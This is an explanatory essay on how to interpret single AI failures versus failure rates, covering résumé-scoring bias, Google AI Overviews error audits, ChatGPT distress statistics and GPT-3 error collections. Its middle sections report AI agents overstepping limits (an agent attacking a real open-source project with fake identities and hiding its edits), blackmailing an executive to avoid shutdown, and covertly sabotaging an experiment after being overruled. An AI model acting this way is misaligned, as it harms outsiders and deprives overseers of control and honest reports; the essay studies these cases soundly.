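A system can also be unfair to individuals without disadvantaging any group on average. Gao and colleagues turned off the models' randomness, so random word choice does not explain why GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to 1,775 pairs of otherwise identical candidates. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) call this kind of pattern "symmetric instability" in *Bias in the Tails*. They had models summarise résumés under different names, then had GPT-4o mini score each candidate from the one sentence in the summary that assessed fit for the job. No group scored significantly lower than another, but in 8.8% of comparisons between two names on the same résumé, one passed and the other failed. The rate was 5.6% when GPT-4o mini read the résumé itself.

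Group averages cannot detect this problem, so people who complain about a single pair may have found a real fault even if they are wrong to call it bias against a group. But the name may not be the main cause, because the summaries whose tone changed most with the name usually also changed a lot in tone when Nghiem and colleagues ran the same name again.

### When one person's case is enough

US employment law allows one person to prove that an employer discriminated against her, even if it treated everyone else fairly. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out how to do this without direct evidence. A rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was turned down, and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her. She can win by persuading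 the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

Her claim is about the cause of one decision, so it doesn't require a rate. An email that read "we don't want a woman in this job" could prove it. The equivalent for an AI system might be a company instruction to the model to prefer men. Statistics could help her case, but a good overall record would not defeat it. In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a racially balanced workforce does not protect an employer from liability for specific acts of discrimination.

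A claim that an employer has a "pattern or practice" of discrimination requires proof of more than isolated or accidental acts. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the government had to show that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure". Of the trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers, eight (0.4%) were Black, compared with 5% of all its employees. The government also called witnesses who described more than 40 instances of discrimination, and the Court said they brought "the cold numbers convincingly to life".

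The numbers established how widespread the problem was, and the witnesses made it harder to explain the numbers away. Under *Teamsters*, once the government proves a pattern of discrimination, courts presume that the company discriminated against each person who applied while the pattern lasted, unless the company shows a lawful reason for rejecting that person.

According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms for screening job applicants discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

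### Harms that nobody thought to measure

Researchers can only calculate the rate of a harm they have thought of, and they often learn of new harms from individual reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Users complained that the model now flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before the release, and it withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began.

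Dai and colleagues accept that one bad experience doesn't necessarily mean the whole system has a problem. They propose that an organisation decide in advance what pattern of reports would lead it to act, then collect reports about a particular system and look for patterns as the reports accumulate. They contrast this with the US consumer finance regulator's complaints database, which passes each complaint to the company concerned but isn't designed to find patterns across complaints.

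Dai and colleagues' main model is the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Those cases showed researchers what to look for, but they had to compare reports across groups to find that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues suggest that analysing the reports by age and sex from the start could have identified this group sooner.

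Social media is a poor guide to how often failures happen because only some failures spread there. People share funny screenshots of a chatbot praising an absurd idea, while a transcription tool that makes mistakes about pregnancy complications may harm a few patients without attracting attention. Even a well-run reporting system can mislead if some groups report more readily than others. Suppose women make up 40% of a bank's loan applicants but send in 70% of the complaints about unfair refusals. If women and men are equally likely to report an unfair refusal, women are unfairly refused at 3.5 times the men's rate. But the rates could also be equal, with women 3.5 times as likely to report a refusal they consider unfair. The complaints justify an investigation, but investigators need the bank's records of accepted and rejected applicants to tell these explanations apart.

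## What does one alarming act by an AI agent show?

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. One alarming act by an agent proves that the agent can act that way in at least one setting, just as one success can prove an ability. The act doesn't show how often the agent would do it again, or why it did so.

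In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt had harmed anyone.

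AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. One run was enough to show that this model did. But this existence claim, like the one about the shop's bot, is limited to the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

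### What the original runs can tell us

AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, so we know how many runs the incident was drawn from. The table combines AISI's counts with the number of Mythos 5 runs given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
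| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped the exercise's limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%. That rate covers every kind of unsanctioned action. The model attacked the open-source project in one of the nine runs, which is about 2% of all 43, with an interval of 0.06% to 12%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in six of the other eight, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer used for the evaluation. The 21% figure is therefore the rate of all unsanctioned actions, not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks real developers.

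Both intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left. A single unusual run may therefore have made others more likely to go wrong. The faulty instructions may also have raised the rate. AISI doubts they explain everything, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

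### Replaying the moment before the attack

One possible innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 did not realise the people it was targeting were real. In its written reasoning, it called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so perhaps it would have stopped had it known. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code.

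A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from that moment and inserted up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the responses of websites and other tools, so nothing the model did reached the internet.

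The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification with each of ten models, for a total of 2,250. In 42% of these replays, the model continued the attack by either preparing or attempting another step. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 of its replays with 16 clarifications. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Ignorance therefore can't fully explain why it continued, and its answers were a poor guide to what it would do.

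An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the summary also included a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays. However, the confidence interval still reaches 31%, and an operator would want no attacks at all after a direct instruction.

The overall average of 42% depends on which models and conditions the researchers chose. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in its 225 replays, and adding another model with the same result would have lowered the average to 38%.

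The replays also start late, when the agent has already picked its target and is about to act. To get the chance of an attack in a complete run, we need two probabilities:

chance of attack = chance of reaching that point × chance of continuing from it

If Mythos 5 reaches that point in one run out of 43 and always continues, the chance of an attack in any given run is about 2%, even though every replay from that point ends in one. The other models' replays started from a history that Mythos 5 had written, so they show whether those models will continue an attack already under way, but not whether they would have started it.

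### A hundred new scenarios

To test whether models would start such an attack themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues used software to generate 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each had a permitted target and opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it gave most often in its reasoning when it did not.

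| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
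| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried it at least once, so the July attack was not peculiar to one run or one model. Mythos 5 tried it far more often than the others. These results support a comparison between the models in these scenarios, which the original incident could not.

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack in the replays but almost never delivered one in this test. Part of the gap arises because the replays also counted preparation. The starting point matters too, because a model may continue an attack that it would not have started. Someone who saw only the replays would therefore have a very different impression of both models from someone who saw only this test.

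The two zeros in the table also mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which seems more reassuring, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of *alignment*, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, while AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations fit the rates, so the rates alone can't settle the question.

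Other figures are uncertain for more ordinary reasons. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may behave differently when it thinks the internet is real.

### Why a scenario's rate is not a rate in use

The 60% for Mythos 5 is a failure rate for one kind of situation. To get a rate in use, we would have to know how often each kind of situation comes up:

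rate in use = sum over situations of (share of uses in that situation × failure rate in it)

If one agent task in a million resembles these exercises, a 60% failure rate would mean 0.6 attacks per million tasks. If one task in 1,000 resembles them, it would mean 600. We can't tell from the 100 scenarios which figure is closer to the truth, because the researchers built all of them to give the agent an opportunity to attack.

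The best-known rates of this kind come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues had 16 models act as an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a control version, with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared.

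The 96% is therefore the rate at which Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail when it had a motive, a secret and hardly any alternative. An agent that sorts invoices and never learns anyone's secrets has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive far more often when it stated that the scenario was real (55.1% of those runs) than when it stated that the scenario was a test (6.5%).

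The follow-up *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers build such scenarios. They think of a situation in which an agent might do harm, simulate it, read the transcripts and revise the set-up. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in 200 runs in total.

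Chance does not plausibly explain a difference that large. But the researchers had refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and if they had refined it against another model, that model might have shown the behaviour instead. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues therefore treat 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not enough to rank models.

Searching existing records gives a better estimate of how often a failure happens in use than building scenarios does. Anthropic did such a search after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in four other incidents during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million.

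However, an agent with no internet connection can't break into an outside system, so transcripts of such agents don't belong in the denominator. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which makes the rate four in 9.2 million, or about one in 2.3 million. This is still not the rate for customer use, because the transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training.

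### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, many of them at AISI, criticised research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

In a famous story from that period, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. We can't tell which from the story, and it leaves out how many meaningless combinations she produced that nobody retold. The psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues later analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs by another chimpanzee, Nim, and studied films of his lessons.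 They concluded that much of what looked like sentences was imitation of his teachers or a response to their prompting.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. They argue that researchers rely on striking transcripts, often lack control conditions or a clear hypothesis, and describe models in words that assume they have beliefs and intentions. They want better methods because they think the risk of scheming deserves serious study.

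The complaint about anecdotes applies to the July incident as it first became public, but much less to the later work. Järviniemi and colleagues varied what the model was told and counted the results over thousands of runs, and the blackmail study had a control version. Terrace similarly replaced a few good stories about Nim with a full record.

The complaint about interpretation still has merit. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For instance, it treated the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was not human, although many human programmers use one. It gave such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack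 of ability doesn't explain them. The bad arguments also all favored the conclusion that he was simulated.

But the maintainer was real, so any model that got the answer wrong would have had to argue that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would include a version in which that belief made the task harder. If Mythos 5 still believed it, the task would be a less likely cause of the error. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect and that they had to rely heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers.

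### What can one act justify?

People who study dangerous behaviour often reply that they don't need to know how often it happens before they take precautions. AISI made this argument about the July attack, saying that its being "possible, sustained, and new" was enough to warrant attention. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues likewise describe their cases as early warning signs, to be studied before developers give agents more authority.

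The reply is right about some precautions, depending on what they cost. Suppose a precaution would prevent a certain kind of harm completely. It is worth taking if:

chance of the harm × damage > cost of the precaution

If blocking internet access costs $100 per test run and an attack on a real project would do $1 million of damage, blocking is worth the cost when the chance of an attack per run is above one in 10,000. One attack in 43 runs is ample evidence that the chance is higher than this, since even the bottom of the confidence interval is about one in 1,700. AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began building monitoring that can stop an agent during a run.

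Withdrawing a model from all its customers is far more disruptive, and the July runs are weak evidence about whether it would be worthwhile, because customers use models with the filters on and mostly for other tasks. To justify a withdrawal, we would need at least a rough estimate of how often the failure happens in customer use, or a reason to expect enormous damage from a single failure.

People alarmed by the incident can therefore conclude that an agent deceived a real person to carry out its task, that several models will attempt similar attacks in simulations, and that operators shouldn't rely on an agent's good judgment to keep it within bounds. They can't conclude that agents often do this in ordinary use, or that Mythos 5 has a lasting desire to deceive.

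Sceptics can point out that researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures and that the causes remain uncertain. But they can't show that a model is safe by citing tests in which it didn't fail. When AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously sabotage safety research in its tests, it cautioned that the models might have recognised the tests and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

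The July attack still matters even if the model thought it was in a simulation, because an agent can make the same mistake outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found a model reasoning that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. The person affected by such a mistake would also be real, as the maintainer was in July.

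## Is it enough to answer that a failure is rare?

Companies often respond to a widely shared AI failure by saying that it is rare. If true, this prevalence claim refutes critics who say that the product usually fails, but it doesn't address the complaint of someone who says that the failure harmed her or that it should never happen. A rare failure can also affect many people if the product has enough users.

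### Google's reply about glue and rocks

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd summaries. One suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another recommended eating one to three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed the rocks answer firsthand and traced it to The Onion, a satirical website.

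Google replied that a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy or leaving dogs in cars. It conceded that other odd and inaccurate overviews were real but said they generally came from searches few people make. It also said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared.

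Google was right to object to fake screenshots, since they prove nothing about the product. It invited anyone who saw a screenshot to run the search themselves. But a sensible answer today doesn't show that an old screenshot was fake, because Google was correcting bad overviews at the time. Platformer reported that the rocks advice had already gone. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the same search can also produce a correct answer and a wrong one seconds apart. Google's records could settle most of these disputes, but outsiders can't see them.

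Outsiders could check part of the claim about uncommon searches. Google cited Google Trends, a public tool that shows how popular a search is, as evidence that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Platformer objected that other failures came from ordinary questions, such as how to get cheese to stick to pizza or what religion US presidents had.

Uncommon searches can also add up to a large number. If 10 million people each ask a question that nobody else asks, that makes 10 million uncommon searches. An overview may also be more likely to go wrong on an unusual question, because there is less good material to draw on. Google said this had happened with the question about rocks, where one of the few relevant pages was a copy of the satire on a geological software company's website.

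### What "one in 7 million" counts

Google's figure counts overviews that broke its content policies. Google describes these overviews as "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". An overview that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening is inaccurate but breaks no such policy, so the figure is not an error rate.

Google said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows a passage from a web page as the answer. It gave no error rate, and the comparison would be true whether both features were wrong 1% of the time or 30% of the time.

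*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined both features on 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview and a snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. If at least one was wrong in each of those cases, and the two features were equally accurate, each would be wrong on at least 16.5% of the pages showing both. Some inconsistencies may not involve an error, but knowing that overviews are as accurate as snippets is still not much reassurance on this subject.

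The rate also depends on whether the denominator is unique queries or views. A unique query counts once, however many people type it. Suppose overviews appear for 7 million different queries, which people type 70 million times in total, and exactly one query always produces a violation. If one person types that query once, the violation appears in one view out of 70 million. If people type it 700,000 times, the violation appears in one view out of 100. Google could truthfully report a rate of one in 7 million unique queries in both cases.

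Google didn't explain how it looked for violations, and outsiders would struggle to check the result. By the rule of three, they would need to examine about 21 million randomly chosen queries and find no violations to show that the rate is probably below one in 7 million. One of the largest independent audits collected 7,583 overviews. Even if none had broken a policy, the audit would only have shown that the rate was probably below about one in 2,500.

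### How often are AI Overviews wrong?

Outsiders can measure ordinary errors more easily because these errors are much more common. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi searched Google for the answers to 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged whether each overview matched the known answer. The Star reports that overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

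The 91% is based on only some of the February overviews. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi could fully assess only 1,609 of them, partly because it needed to find the exact passages they cited. That sample is still large enough to put the error rate for such overviews between about 7% and 10%, if GPT-5 judged them correctly. The overviews Oumi left out may have had a higher or lower error rate.

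Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Google made a corrected version of the test, and its Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This largely answers the first objection but not the second, because the corrected version reuses about a quarter of the original questions and adds no others. The 9% is therefore an error rate for hard trivia, and the rate for everyday searches could be higher or lower.

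Two academic audits used different questions and different definitions of failure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and checked each claim in the resulting overviews against the pages it cited. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and had an AI model grade the overviews by criteria doctors wrote for each question.

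| Audit | What counted as a failure | Sample | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Wrong answer to the question | 1,609 overviews | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim that the cited pages don't support | 98,020 claims | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, general check | Any factually incorrect information | 861 overviews | 6.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, specific check | An inaccurate or harmful claim that doctors had named in advance | 2,065 overviews | 22.2% |

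The two health figures, 6.6% and 22.2%, come from the same audit. The specific check applied only to questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when a drug could become toxic within days. Of the overviews that passed the general check, 28% still contained a mistake of this kind. Google could accurately quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one. Neither is a rate for all health searches, because the questions came from a test set and were longer than most people's searches.

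The 11% in Xu and colleagues' audit may overstate the problem, because they didn't read social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. But support from a source doesn't make a claim true. The overview about eating rocks would probably have passed the audit, since it faithfully reported the satirical page it linked to.

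### Rate, number of uses and severity

People who want to know how much harm a product does need more than its failure rate. They also need to know how often people use it and how bad the failures are:

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × average harm per failure

Even the number of failures can be hard to calculate. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated that a 9% error rate could mean 225 billion false or misleading overviews a year, given that Google handles over 5 trillion searches. But 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate is right only if half of all searches produce an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one on 13.7% of trending searches, which would make the total about 62 billion. Both totals are very large, and both assume that overviews are as unreliable on everyday searches as on hard trivia.

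Most of these errors probably do little harm. The Star describes an overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in 1986. A wrong answer about medication, however, could injure someone. Because some failures do much more harm than others, it is better to calculate the expected harm for each kind separately and add them up.

Suppose a search engine gives a billion answers, and 9% contain trivial errors that cost the reader an average of one cent. Those 90 million errors cost $900,000 in total. Suppose also that one answer in 10 million leads to an injury that costs $1 million. Those 100 injuries cost $100 million in total, more than 100 times as much as the trivial errors. A company that halved its error rate by fixing only trivial errors would barely reduce the harm.

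### Small percentages of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table shows these percentages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied them by roughly 800 million weekly users to get numbers of people.

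| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

We can't add these numbers together, because some people show more than one sign. The numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detection system may flag more people who don't have it than people who do. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis, and the system flags all of them but also wrongly flags another 0.05% of users. OpenAI would report 0.07%, and most of those people would have been flagged wrongly. The system may also miss people, so the true share could be higher than the estimate.

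These figures measure users' distress, not failures by the model. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. To estimate how many people received a bad response, we need another rate:

people who receive a bad response = people in distress × share of them who get one

OpenAI did not publish that share for real conversations. It estimated that an update had cut responses falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. If those were shares of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, 42,000 of them would still get a bad response each week in the first case and 420 in the second.

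OpenAI did publish absolute rates for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. We therefore can't multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million to estimate the number of failures in ordinary use.

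### Who has the denominator?

Anyone who doubts a company's claim that a failure is rare might check a public database of AI incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Both collect reports of harm, largely from the news, but don't record how often people used the systems without harm.

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that reported harms could double in a year because the systems fail more often, because people use them twice as much, or because reporting and detection improve. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that incident counts can't measure risk without data on use and on what share of incidents people report.

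The numerator is unreliable too. The OECD's monitor counts *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) as one entry, although it concerns millions of wrong answers a day. The monitor can also split one incident into several entries when news articles about it appear months apart, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

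*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that large companies in English-speaking countries appear too often because the media write about them more. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a similar collection for AI agents. It cautions that the collection's counts depend on who publishes reports, and that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. A company with few entries may therefore have safer products, fewer users or less press coverage.

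Self-driving cars are the main exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it keeps records of the miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate collisions per mile.

For most other AI products, only the company has such records. According to an article by the AI Incident Database, companies collect complaints and bug reports, but those best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that public databases lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need.

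Santoro wants health records to flag each decision that an AI system informed, so that hospitals can count them. He also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, since an average can hide a high rate in one group. Hospitals would still have to choose whether to divide the number of harmed patients by the number of AI outputs, AI-informed decisions or visits involving AI, and each choice would give a different rate.

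When nobody has usage data, Abraham and colleagues suggest estimating use indirectly and asking a panel of experts to judge whether a type of incident is, for example, rare or rapidly expanding. For deepfakes, they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This is a rough guide, because people can bookmark a tool they don't use, or use one they haven't bookmarked. The panel's judgment could help a government decide whether to act, but it wouldn't provide a failure rate.

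Xu and colleagues ask Google to publish performance targets for each topic and to give independent researchers access to data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes collecting incident data automatically and setting up an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. Such an agency could find out why a failure happened, but it would also need usage data to work out how often such failures happen.

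### When is rarity a good answer?

Saying that a failure is rare is a good reply to a critic who concludes from the answers about glue and rocks that AI Overviews usually give absurd advice. Overviews got about nine in ten hard factual questions right in early 2026, and people shared those two answers because they were so strange. Google could fairly say that they did not represent most people's experience, even though it published no error rate to support this.

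Saying that a failure is rare is a poor reply to someone with a complaint about a particular answer. Bonk (2026) reported a ruling on such a complaint in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*, a court has grouped mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding. If a family claims that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death, the company can't answer by pointing to millions of other conversations that went well.

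Rarity also doesn't excuse breaking an absolute prohibition. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the company must show that the failure is rare enough for harm of that size. One failure in 7 million conversations would be an excellent record if the failure were silly cooking advice. But if an assistant held 700 million conversations a week and gave someone usable instructions for a biological weapon in one of every 7 million, it would do so about 100 times a week.

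Finally, the reply is weak when only the company can check it. The company chooses what counts as a failure, what to divide by and which figures to publish, and it has an interest in the result. People therefore have less reason to rely on its figure than on one outsiders can reproduce, though the figure may still be correct. Google could let independent researchers draw a random sample of real searches, with personal details removed, and grade the overviews by a definition of error published in advance. A few thousand searches would be enough to estimate the rate of ordinary errors. To check a rate as low as one in 7 million, the researchers would also need to examine how Google looks for violations and test how many it misses.

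## What did the collections of language-model errors show?

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers and enthusiasts compiled lists of mistakes by language models, often to argue that the models did not understand what they wrote. The lists cover GPT-2, GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have since replaced these, so we can't use the lists to estimate how often current models fail. But the compilers documented many of the limits of their evidence, and the arguments that followed depended on the difference between a single failure and a failure rate.

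### The 157 tests of GPT-3

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-3 with Ernest Davis, who later gave it the six stories about awkward questions. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the tests. Each test gave GPT-3 the beginning of a short passage to continue. In one, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

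Marcus and Davis published this and five other failures in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, under the headline claim that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". They linked to the complete results. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers, which were nearly right or just barely possible.

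They called these totals "essentially meaningless" and urged researchers not to use the tests as a benchmark. They had written the prompts to be difficult and tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They then threw out the prompts it continued sensibly, without recording how many. About 80 different prompts remained, which could be most of an original 100 or fewer than a tenth of an original 1,000, so the published results don't show how often the game failed.

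Some prompts also appear in the totals more often than others. Marcus and Davis ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3's randomness turned off and once with it on. They ran the grape juice prompt four times because they had left out a word on the first two runs, so it accounts for four of the 70 failures.

GPT-3 also got two of the six printed prompts right, but the article left those answers out. In the article, GPT-3 suggests sawing a door in half to get a dining table into the living room. At the other randomness setting, it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another printed failure, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3's text then turns to the history of a cremation association. With randomness off, GPT-3 continued the same story sensibly. The printed answers prove that GPT-3 could write such nonsense, but not that these prompts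 usually produced it.

To support the article's warning that people could never really trust GPT-3, Marcus and Davis needed only failures that users can't predict, and they found many. They got the right answer about grape juice by turning the prompt into a multiple-choice question, but pointed out that a user can't know beforehand which wording will work. Their conclusion that GPT-3 learned "correlations between words, and nothing more" is a far stronger claim. It has to account for the 71 successes as well as the failures, and whether any number of failures could establish it is a separate question.

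### Why retesting only the failures is misleading

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six printed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he reported a score of 4.5 out of 6, with four answers clearly right and half a point for a fifth, about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. He also retested nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly he marked them. He concluded that newer models tend to stop failing critics' examples within a year or two, though he said this didn't prove Marcus wrong about what the models lacked.

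Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had tested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he "could only detect improvement". A new model can't do worse on a prompt the old one failed. And if chance affects the answers, some failures will turn into successes even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 80 prompts, and every run is independent. It passes 40 the first time. The table shows the expected results of retesting exactly the same model.

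| Prompts retested | Passes the first time | Expected passes the second time | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 it failed | 0 | 20 | Large improvement |
| The 40 it passed | 40 | 20 | Large decline |
| All 80 | 40 | 40 | None |

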